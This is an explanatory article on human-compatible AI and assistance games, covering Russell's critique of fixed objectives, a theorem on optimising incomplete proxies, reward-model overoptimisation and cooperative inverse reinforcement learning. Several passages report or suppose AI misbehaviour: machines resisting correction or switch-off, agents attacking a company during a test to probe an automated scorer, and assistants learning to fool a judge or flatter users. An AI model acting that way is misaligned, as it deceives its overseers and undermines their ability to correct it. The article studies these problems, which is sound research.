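# Human-compatible AI: how to train machines that learn what people want by interacting with them

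## Why a fixed objective is not enough

Human-compatible AI is a research programme. Its central claim is that designers should build machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it from them while operating, rather than machines that maximise an objective fixed in advance. The programme's best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He helped to teach the way of thinking he argues against through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig.

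The programme got an institutional home in August 2016, when the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced that the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had given Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre under Russell. In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) names that institute and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency as further funders. The first collaborators came from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan, and one of them, Tom Griffiths, was a psychologist. Some of the research topics Conn reports were technical, such as learning people's values from text and video. Others were closer to philosophy, such as how to handle words like "health" and "death" that nobody can define completely, or how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

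### Rewards, policies and ratings

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action. For a chess program it might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. A policy is the rule by which a person or machine chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. In reinforcement learning, a program begins with a poor policy, tries actions, receives the numbers and adjusts the policy so that the total grows. The usual target is the expected value of

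r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

This works well when somebody can write the reward function down. Nobody can write one down for a tactful letter or a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets round the difficulty by learning the reward function from people's judgements. Raters look at two outputs, A and B, and pick the better one. Researchers then fit a second program, the reward model, which gives each output a number r, and they choose the numbers so that the gap predicts the raters' choices:

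probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of raters choose A, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the system's earlier behaviour. AI companies used this method to turn programs that predicted the next word into chat assistants that follow instructions.

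### The standard model

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses the term "standard model" for the arrangement in which a person supplies an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He traces the underlying idea, that an intelligent action is one that can be expected to achieve one's objectives, from Aristotle through eighteenth-century mathematics to modern economics. A route-finding program receives a destination and a cost for each road, and it finds the route with the lowest total cost. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function and a discount factor. Control engineers, statisticians and economists use the same approach under other names.

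Giving machines a fixed objective has worked well in some cases. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017, both by searching for moves that served a known objective. But chess and Go are unusual because the objective is complete, meaning that the rules determine who wins and nothing else on the board matters.

Russell thinks a fixed objective works badly in the open world, and that the problem gets worse as machines improve. People care about far more than they can list, so any objective they write will almost certainly leave something out. A weak machine with a faulty objective does limited damage, because it finds only the ordinary ways of raising its score and people can step in. A more capable machine searches a wider range of actions, including some that the designer never thought to forbid. It may also act early to keep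 anything from stopping it, including people who try to correct it. Russell assumes only that the machine is very competent and that people specify their wishes imperfectly. The machine doesn't have to be conscious or develop goals by itself.

He says the standard model makes a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable". This claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejected one step of that argument in 2019. She held that a truly intelligent machine would have the common sense and social judgement that keep people from pursuing a goal to absurd lengths. But a machine can know what somebody meant without acting on it. A system trained to maximise a written score may predict that its designers would dislike the result, even though that prediction does not affect the score. Whether training on human text makes a system give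 enough weight to what people want is an empirical question, and neither side's argument does much to settle it.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes three principles to replace the standard model. He intends them as guidance for the people who design machines, not as lines of code.

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine is uncertain at the start what those preferences are.
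3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. "Behaviour" covers choices, commands and requests. In Russell's later essay, it also covers inaction, the objects people make and the institutions they live in.

The first principle is itself a fixed objective in a sense, but it refers to what people want, which the machine has to find out. The formal version is the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant (the machine that acts on the person's behalf) share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. The standard model is then a special case, for jobs where somebody can state the whole objective.

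The second principle would do little without the third. Suppose a heating controller assigns equal odds to a person wanting 18 degrees and wanting 22, and the person's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from the preferred temperature. If the controller can never learn more, its best policy is to set 20 degrees and leave it there. It then behaves exactly like a standard-model machine whose fixed objective is the average of the two possibilities. Russell argues more generally that uncertainty about the objective changes a machine's behaviour only when more evidence can arrive. For him, the real difference between the two models is therefore that information flows from people to the machine while it is running.

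Russell acknowledges that the new model leaves some problems unsolved. People make mistakes, and a machine that took every human action as a perfect expression of preference would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. People also disagree with one another. Their preferences change too, so a machine could cheat by nudging them towards wanting things that are easier to supply. Giving up the fixed objective replaces the problem of writing down everything people want with the problem of inferring it correctly from what they do. This is worthwhile only if the first problem is as bad as Russell believes.

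### What happens when an objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, both then at the Berkeley centre, worked out a case in which it is that bad. They describe the world by a list of L attributes, and people want more of each one. True utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, which they express as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 on the state of the world s, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The designer cannot mention everything, so the machine receives a proxy, a score that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go. They assume nothing else about how the machine works.

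Their main theorem concerns where this ends. Pick any level of true utility, however dismal. A machine that fully maximises the stated score will end at or below that level, whichever attributes the designer mentioned, if two conditions hold:

- For every level u, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
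- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Among the feasible states that people would still find acceptable, one has the highest stated score. From that state, the machine can raise the score further by reducing an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a mentioned one. The maximum of the stated score must therefore lie outside the acceptable states, and a machine that keeps raising the score will leave them. The compactness condition is also necessary. When it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete score that a machine may push to its maximum while true utility keeps returning to a tolerable level.

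For example, suppose nine units of a resource are divided among three goods, in amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃. The true value to people is ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃. With logarithms, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and having almost none of a good is terrible. The designer tells the machine about only the first two goods, so its score is ln x₁ + ln x₂. The machine starts from (1, 1, 7) and raises the first two goods equally by taking units from the third.

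| Amounts (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Stated score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7) | 0.00 | 1.95 |
| (2, 2, 5) | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| (4.4, 4.4, 0.2) | 2.96 | 1.35 |
| (4.49, 4.49, 0.02) | 3.00 | −0.91 |

At first, pursuing the incomplete objective helps people, because the third good is in surplus and the machine moves resources away from it. Anyone who tested the machine over this stretch would approve it. After (3, 3, 3) the same behaviour does harm, but the change doesn't show in the stated score. The tradeoff is worst at the end of the run, where the machine gains 0.04 on its stated score between the last two rows and destroys 2.26 of true value. True value can fall without limit as the third good approaches zero, even though the stated score can never exceed 3.01.

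The example also shows why the conditions matter. If a law guaranteed at least one unit of the third good, the machine would stop at (4, 4, 1). True value would then be 2.77, less than the best available 3.30 but still more than the initial 1.95. The guarantee would keep the omitted good from falling low enough to cause disaster. If true value were instead x₁ + x₂ + x₃, every way of splitting nine units would be worth nine, and neglecting the third good would do no harm. The damage comes from scarcity combined with diminishing returns, which often occur together in ordinary life, but not always.

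Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a service that recommends content. Four things matter equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their squares may add up to no more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the score, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimizes this score, overall utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens for every other pair of attributes. If no attribute can go below zero, maximizing the score gives the two scored attributes about 7.07 each and the other two nothing, for a total of 14.1. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20.

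The theorem covers every optimisation method, but it is hard to apply to a particular product because it describes what happens in the limit. Real systems stop well short of the maximum, and the theorem does not predict when the decline begins. It also applies only to objectives that omit something altogether, so it does not cover an objective that includes everything people care about but measures some of it badly. The safest reading is that more optimisation of an incomplete score should not reassure anyone, and that early success is poor evidence about what comes later.

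### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting a person revise the objective while the machine is running, instead of having a designer set it once. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and then keeps the objective, replaces it, or switches the machine off.

Regular checks alone guarantee little. If the machine may do anything that raises its score, it could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check. The person's safest choice is then to switch it off immediately, for a benefit of zero. The analysis therefore also assumes that the machine is efficient, meaning that it takes resources from an omitted attribute only to use them for a mentioned one.

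Under that assumption, a usable rule is to mention the most sensitive attributes. An attribute's sensitivity is the true value of a little more of it, divided by the resources this takes. In the three-goods example, the sensitivity of each good is 1/x. At (1, 1, 7) the sensitivities are 1, 1 and 1/7, so the person should mention the first two goods. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the person always mentions the most sensitive attributes, small improvements in the stated score are real improvements. This holds until the most sensitive omitted attribute becomes as sensitive as the mentioned ones. In the example that happens at (3, 3, 3), where all three sensitivities are 1/3 and the person should switch the machine off.

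The guarantee depends on how much the machine does between checks. If it adds one unit to each of the first two goods between checks, the person sees (2, 2, 5), then (3, 3, 3), and stops it at the best point. If it adds one and a half units instead, the person first sees (2.5, 2.5, 4), worth 3.22, and has good reason to let it continue. At the next check the state is (4, 4, 1) and true value has dropped to 2.77. So the machine must not change the world faster than people can notice and respond, and a faster machine needs more frequent checks to stay equally safe.

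A different approach forbids the machine to change anything not named in its score. This also prevents the decline, but the machine must then protect a large set of things that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two approaches leads to the best possible state. At each check, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds the rest constant. Starting from (1, 1, 7), the state could move to (4, 1, 4), then (2.5, 2.5, 4), then (3.25, 2.5, 3.25). The true value would rise to 2.77, 3.22 and 3.27 at these steps, and would continue towards 3.30.

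This interaction demands a lot of the person, who must see the whole state of the world, including the parts that were too hard to measure for the original score, and know which attribute matters most at that moment. The paper leaves uncertain preferences, human irrationality and groups of people with different wishes for later work. The person must also remain able to change the score or use the off switch, and a machine that maximises its current score may do better by preventing both. The theorem is a good argument for interaction, but it gives little guidance on how an ordinary, distracted person could provide it.

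### Agents that pursue the scorer

A prominent recent case suggests that capable systems can pursue a score at the expense of what the score was for. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

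The incident fits Russell's argument fairly closely. A pass from an automated scorer stands for part of what the testers wanted, and the agents directed their effort at the scorer. But one incident cannot establish the general claim. METR did not investigate whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. The last question matters most here, because if training the agents to maximise a fixed reward caused the behaviour, the incident is evidence against the standard model. If something else caused it, a machine trained on Russell's principles might have the same fault.

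### The objection from RLHF

One could object that the field has already moved past fixed objectives. Instead of having developers write a reward function for a chat assistant, RLHF learns one from people, which sounds a lot like the third principle.

Defenders of the programme answer that RLHF learns from people in one stage and stops learning in the next. Raters compare outputs, researchers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and training then usually freezes the reward model and maximises the reward it predicts. The learned reward is now a fixed objective, like the handwritten one in the standard model. It is a single best guess with no record of where it is uncertain, and the system in training cannot ask a rater for clarification. People only supply labels in this process, whereas in an assistance game the person acts in the same situation as the assistant and may choose actions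 partly to teach it.

Experiments support the worry about maximising a learned reward. In 2023 Tien and colleagues trained reward models on preferences between pairs of behaviours in simulated robot tasks. On a task in which a robot feeds a person, the reward model predicted 96% of unseen preferences correctly. A policy trained to maximise it succeeded only 40% of the time, while a policy trained on the true reward always succeeded. The learned reward gave the first policy a higher score than the second (106.5 against 68.8), although their true rewards were −45.4 and 128.9. On a task of scratching a person's itch, the reward model was 92% accurate on unseen preferences, but the policy trained on it never succeeded. A reward model can be right about nearly all the behaviour that people have compared and still be wrong about the behaviour that maximising it produces. This mechanism does not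 depend on robots, but the tasks were small simulations and their failure rates do not carry over to language models.

The theorem about omitted attributes applies to RLHF less directly. A reward model can in principle pick up anything that influences a rater's choice, but it cannot pick up what raters fail to notice, such as an error in a field they do not know, or the effect of a year's advice on the person who takes it. The learned reward omits these things, so it is incomplete in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. RLHF's penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour does stop the optimisation early, perhaps while it is still doing good. In the three-goods example, this would mean stopping near (3, 3, 3). But nobody can tell from the stated score where that point lies, so somebody has to find it by checking the results against a better judgement of what people want.

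RLHF as practiced in 2025 and 2026 no longer matches the simple description. Developers often repeat the cycle: they collect new comparisons on the latest model's outputs, refit the reward model and train again. The reward is then fixed only within each round, which is fairly close to the regular updates in the theorem's remedy. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but these are still a fixed set of data. Companies also use ratings from users after release, which continue to provide new information but can teach an assistant to flatter.

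Other changes move back towards the standard model. Much of the reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming now takes its reward from a program that checks the answer or runs the tests. Elsewhere, people write the rules and a language model grades the outputs against them. These methods are cheap. Their checks may cover most of what matters for a proof or a piece of code, but they cover much less for an agent that works for hours on other people's computers.

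The criticism that RLHF freezes its objective therefore applies strongly to a single training run, but less so to a product over its whole life. Even when training is repeated, however, the developer learns between rounds, from raters who are mostly not the people the assistant will serve. The assistant does not usually keep explicit probabilities over what a particular person might want, update them as the person acts, and use its remaining uncertainty to decide what to do next.

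## Setting up the problem as a game between a person and a machine

To build an assistant that learns a person's wishes while helping them, a researcher must first specify the task precisely enough for a computer to simulate. The standard way to do this is the assistance game, in which the person and the machine share a reward function that only the person knows at first.

### The parts of the game

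*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition of this game that most later work follows. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a small cooking task, in which a person and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). At every step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. The person can't name the meal, which imitates the trouble people have stating what they want.

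The task has these parts:

- **States**, written s: everything about the world that both players can see. Here it is the amount of each ingredient prepared so far.
- **Two sets of actions**, one for the person (h) and one for the assistant (a). In the kitchen each player has the same four options, but in general the sets can differ.
- **A transition rule**, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
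- **Possible hidden goals**, written θ. Here there are two, sandwich and soup.
- **A shared reward function**, R(s, h, a; θ). Both players get 1 for finishing the meal the person wants and 0 otherwise.
- **A starting distribution** over first states and hidden goals, which both players know. It might give each meal a probability of one half.
- **A discount factor** γ, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

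Play begins with a random draw from the starting distribution. Only the person sees the goal. From then on, both the person and the assistant see the state and each other's actions. Because they share the reward, both gain when the assistant understands the goal, so the designer doesn't have to add a bonus for teaching or asking questions.

The starting distribution has to be common knowledge because a person who knows where the assistant's belief started and how it changes can work out what the assistant currently believes and choose an action that corrects it.

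The same parts can describe a chat assistant. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the state consists of the conversation so far and anything else the assistant can change, such as a codebase. The hidden goal is a plain-language description of what the user means. The reward is the value of the final result under that goal, minus the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and receiving wrong results. The researcher must also decide who can end the conversation. A wrong answer is final if the assistant's answer ends the conversation, but if the user can reply with a correction, a wrong answer lowers the reward but also gives the assistant information.

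### What the players try to maximise

A policy for the person and a policy for the assistant together have a joint expected return. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

J(πᴴ, πᴬ) = E[ R(s₁, h₁, a₁; θ) + γR(s₂, h₂, a₂; θ) + … + γᵀ⁻¹R(s_T, h_T, a_T; θ) ]

Here πᴴ is the person's policy, πᴬ the assistant's, and T the number of steps. J is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, averaged over the possible starting states, hidden goals and outcomes when both players follow their policies. If γ is 0.9 and the pair always finish the right meal at the second step, J is 0.9.

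The formula scores the pair. An assistant that reads signals well will still score badly with a person who sends signals it doesn't expect.

The person knows θ, so her policy can depend on it directly. The assistant's policy has to depend on the history, meaning the states and actions so far, because the current state doesn't show who did what. For example, the person probably wants soup if she prepared the tomatoes on the counter, but tomatoes that the assistant prepared aren't evidence of what she wants.

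Researchers differ on whether the person's policy should also depend on the assistant's belief. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) lets the policy depend on it, because someone who has already made it clear that she wants soup has no reason to signal it again. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the belief out for simplicity.

### From hidden goals to cooperation

The idea of an assistant that serves a hidden goal is older than the term "assistance game". *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) describes an assistant that watches a person pursue a goal it can't observe and picks actions to reduce the total cost. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) called this model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task in which the next state depends only on the current state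 and action.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) gave the full account in a journal article with the same title as the 2007 paper. The person might be cooking one of several dishes, or looking for one of many folders on a computer. The two players take turns, and the assistant can choose to do nothing on any of its turns. The researcher supplies the person's policy as part of the problem. The policy need not be good, but it is fixed, so the person in this model never changes her behaviour to help the assistant understand her.

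Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player with choices of her own. They were responding to two flaws they saw in aligning machines with people through inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine infers a person's reward function by watching them act. First, a robot that copies the reward function of a person who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself. The shared reward function fixes this, because the robot's reward depends on the person getting coffee. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. But making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and let the learner try.

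### Paperclips and staples

In their example of teaching, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, and the robot starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

A person with θ = 0.49 values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot assumes that people always do this, it concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average a staple is worth 0.75, so the robot expects 90 staples to be worth 67.5 and 50 of each item to be worth 50. It therefore makes 90 staples. They are actually worth only 45.9 to her, and the total, including her own two staples, is 46.92.

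If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00. The robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, for a total of 51. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

This signal is the best choice over a range of values of θ. Making two staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each gives 51. The second is larger when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, a person who leans towards paperclips should also make one of each when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report this range for the best pair of policies. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

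In this example, teaching does only slightly better than performing, and nearly all the benefit comes from the robot learning at all. If the robot learned nothing, it would make 50 of each, and the average total over all values of θ would be 51.5. The average rises to 69 when the robot learns from a person who simply makes what she likes, and to about 69.3 when she teaches. The extra benefit of teaching goes to people who are close to indifferent, because their ordinary behaviour is the most misleading.

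Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator steered a robot across a grid, and the robot then had to collect reward from a new starting point. A demonstrator that sought only reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator that aimed to teach visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, teaching did better on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost through its mistaken estimate. The experiment shows that teaching helps such a learner, but the demonstrators were programs, so it doesn't show whether people teach this way.

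A good demonstration gives the learner the right idea of the goal, even if it means doing the task slightly less well. Designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate this way, and a machine designed to treat every demonstration as only an attempt to do the task well may draw the wrong conclusion about the goal.

Lazarski and Fisac describe a case in which such a misreading leaves the person with no way to get what she wants. A person and a robot take turns to build one of two four-block shapes. Once two blocks are stacked, shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B allows it at the side or on top. The person wants A and puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is merely building reckons that somebody who wanted A would always do this and somebody who wanted B would do it half the time. If its belief in A started at 25%, the new belief is

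0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%

so the robot still bets on B and finishes that shape. Putting the block on top would have led to B as well. The same thing happens whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third. A robot that expects teaching does better. Somebody who wanted B could have made that obvious by placing the block on top, so the robot takes the block at the side as a sign of A. Some researchers worry that such a robot will misread people who are not trying to teach, which makes the choice of human model important.

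### Turning the person into part of the world

Planning for two players at once is awkward, so researchers usually simplify the game by fixing the person's policy. They specify how likely the person is to take each action, given the state and her hidden goal. In the kitchen example, the person might choose ingredients based on her recipe and what is already on the counter, without considering what the robot will do.

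To the assistant, the person is then part of the environment rather than a player, and her behaviour depends on θ. This makes the problem a single-agent one called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent must act without seeing the whole state. Here the state is the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s but never θ, and treats each action by the person as a clue to θ. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues with showing in 2020 that finding the best assistant for a fixed person is equivalent to solving this POMDP.

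Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistant can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about the person's goal, without storing the whole history. It updates this belief by multiplying the old probability of each goal by the probability that a person with that goal would take the observed action, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose 80% of people who want a sandwich start with bread and 20% of people who want soup do. If the two meals began equally likely and the person starts with bread, the probability the assistant assigns to the sandwich rises from 50% to 80%.

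### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Planning is difficult because a good plan must account for what the assistant will learn later. An action is valuable partly because of the clues that may follow it, and those clues change which later actions are best. In the kitchen example, each step has 16 possible pairs of actions, so ten steps have about 1.1 trillion possible sequences. Keeping only a belief avoids storing the sequences, but the planner must still find a good action for every belief that might arise.

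Fern and colleagues proved that this is hard even when the person's policy is fixed and the world has no randomness of its own. Deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete. Roughly, this means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a fast method for such problems. But this is a worst-case result. It relies on games in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late, which Fern and colleagues themselves call pathological.

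Some versions of the game are easier to solve. Fern and colleagues studied one in which the assistant can offer help that the person uses if it is useful and otherwise ignores without penalty. In that version, a simple policy that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal. On average, it falls short by at most the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal is. With eight equally likely goals, the entropy is three bits, so the assistant misses at most three units of bonus on average. Lazarski and Fisac identified another group of games, in which one well-chosen action by the person reveals the goal, and solved them exactly.

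The problem grows again if the person also adapts to the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who chooses the robot's action and a rule telling the person what to do under each possible goal. This turns the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, but the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. With four ingredient choices and two recipes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 options at each step. With ten recipes, it has about 4.2 million. Malik and colleagues avoid searching over these rules by working out the person's best reply to each robot plan directly. This leaves only the robot's four actions to search at each step, though the robot still has to plan over beliefs. Their method also works for people who make mistakes, as long as the chance of each action depends on how good it is.

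Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study games that a person and a machine play over many rounds. They show that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would achieve. They also give algorithms that approach this level. Individual games may turn out much better than the guarantee.

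Even players with unlimited computing power face a practical obstacle, because the best pair of policies assumes that they could agree on a plan before the person learned the goal. A code such as "tomatoes first means soup" helps only if both players use it, and nobody can program the person. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the players learn a code by playing, but this requires the person, as well as the machine, to follow a prescribed learning algorithm. The guarantee on the players' performance improves faster when they start with a shared way of translating the person's actions into assistant policies. Ignoring constants, the possible shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is about 0.01 with this shared translation and 0.1 without it, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

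### Learning while acting

A designer could avoid much of this by first estimating the person's reward function and then maximising the estimate. Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 for combining learning and acting in a single process instead. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' summary of the result, an assistant that does this can satisfy people's preferences better than conventional reward learning.

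In the kitchen example, Malik and colleagues describe a plan in which the robot prepares meat at the first step, since both meals need one unit of it, and watches what the person does. If she begins with bread, the robot adds a second unit of bread to finish the sandwich. If she begins with tomatoes, the robot adds more tomatoes while she adds the bread to finish the soup. Either meal takes two steps. A robot that must learn before it acts would stand idle during the first step. The sandwich would still take two steps, but the soup would take three, because three units would remain after the first step and the two players can prepare only two units per step. With γ = 0.9, the delay reduces the soup's value from 0.9 to 0.81.

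So the single process helps when some actions are useful under several goals, or when the assistant can delay a choice until it knows more, but not when people can supply all the relevant information in advance.

The single process is harder to solve because it requires planning over beliefs about the goal. An assistant that knows the goal, or treats an estimate as if it were the goal, faces an ordinary planning problem with a known reward, for which researchers have many good methods. In practice, people approximate the single process. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues look only a step ahead, and Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to predict the goal and then search with it. Fern and colleagues concede that simpler purpose-built solutions could have handled the domains in which they tested their assistants, but they value the general framework because a designer would not have to start again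 for each new task.

### How the game differs from other kinds of training

| Method | Who knows the goal | When information about it flows | Does the machine gain by asking? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The designer, who writes it as a reward function | Before and during training, through the rewards | No, because the reward function is already settled | A high total of the written reward |
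| Learning from demonstrations | The demonstrator | Before the machine acts alone | Usually not, because it only watches | High reward under the goal inferred from the demonstrations |
| RLHF | Raters, each with their own judgement | When raters compare outputs, between rounds of training | Only if raters prefer answers that ask | A high score from the reward model |
| Assistance game | The person receiving help | Throughout, while both are acting | Yes, if the answer improves later actions by more than the question costs | High reward under the person's actual goal |

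The rows describe pure types, and real systems mix them. Learning from demonstrations is an assistance game with two phases, in which the person first teaches and the machine then acts alone. Some language model training already has the structure of the game. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a program plays a user with a particular intent, the assistant is given only the conversation, and judges who can see the intent then score the result.

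Laidlaw and colleagues claim that assistance games remove an incentive for deception found in RLHF. An RLHF rater who mistakes a bad answer for a good one rewards the system for misleading her. In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on her real goal. This holds in the mathematical game, but in training somebody or something has to calculate the reward. They suggest that, for language models, a second model could be given a description of the task and judge whether the assistant completed it. An assistant trained this way has no incentive to fool the simulated user, but it may still learn to fool the judge. The judge is harder to deceive than an RLHF rater who sees one reply, because it is given the goal and the whole conversation.

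### What the set-up assumes and what the designer must supply

The basic game has one person, whose goal stays the same. It must be extended to cover groups or changing goals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the goal change from round to round, but only if the sequence of goals is fixed before play begins. They prove that learning has basic limits when the goals can depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

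The game also requires the person to know her own goal. People often find out what they like by trying things, and their early choices then reflect curiosity more than preference. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this requirement and studies a robot that helps somebody who is still learning her preferences.

Finally, the standard analysis assumes that the starting distribution is correct. A lopsided distribution can do harm, as in the block-building case, but one that leaves out the true goal is worse. If the person in the kitchen wants an omelette and the robot's distribution includes only sandwiches and soup, nothing she does can raise the omelette's probability above zero, because each update multiplies the old probability. The robot may instead become very sure that she wants soup. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) point out that inferring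 goals is hard when there are many possible goals or when the possibilities are hard to specify. They propose an assistant that skips the inference and tries to increase the person's control over her surroundings.

A designer who adopts the game replaces the single objective with a set of possible goals. The designer must list these goals, or find a way to generate them, and say how likely each one is. Each goal needs a reward function, which can be incomplete in the same ways as a fixed objective. The designer must also specify how the world responds to actions, how much questions burden the person, and how much mistakes harm them.

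The actions available to the person also matter, because they determine what she can communicate. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the person can either do nothing or tell the assistant the entire reward function in one turn. Until she does, the assistant's best policy balances the reward it expects against its ability to serve many different goals later. In the kitchen example, the person can only cook, so the assistant has to infer the recipe from the ingredients she uses.

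The designer must also supply a human model, which describes how a person with each goal would behave. Without it, the assistant can't learn anything about the person's goal from her actions, since the same block at the side can be evidence for shape A or shape B, depending on the model.

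## Working out what a person wants from what they do and say

An assistant that sees a person take tomatoes out of the fridge could conclude that she wants soup, that she wants to reach something behind them, or that she picked them up by mistake. Its conclusion depends on its model of human behavior, and if that model is bad, the assistant can become more certain of the wrong goal the longer it watches.

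### Boltzmann rationality

The most widely used human model assumes that people tend to choose the better option, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

probability of choosing c under goal θ = e^(β·r(c; θ)) / (sum of e^(β·r(c′; θ)) over every option c′)

Here r(c; θ) is what option c is worth to somebody with goal θ. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula RLHF uses to predict raters' choices.

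The assistant uses these probabilities to update its belief in the way already described, which is known as Bayes' rule. Suppose two goals are equally likely and the assistant asks the person to compare options A and B. Under the first goal A is worth 2 more than B, and under the second it is worth 1 less. With β = 1, somebody with the first goal picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.88, and somebody with the second goal picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^1) = 0.27. If the person picks A, the probability of the first goal becomes

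0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.77

If she picks B, it drops to 0.14. The size of the change depends heavily on β. Picking A would raise the probability of the first goal only to 0.54 if β were 0.1, but to 0.95 if β were 3.

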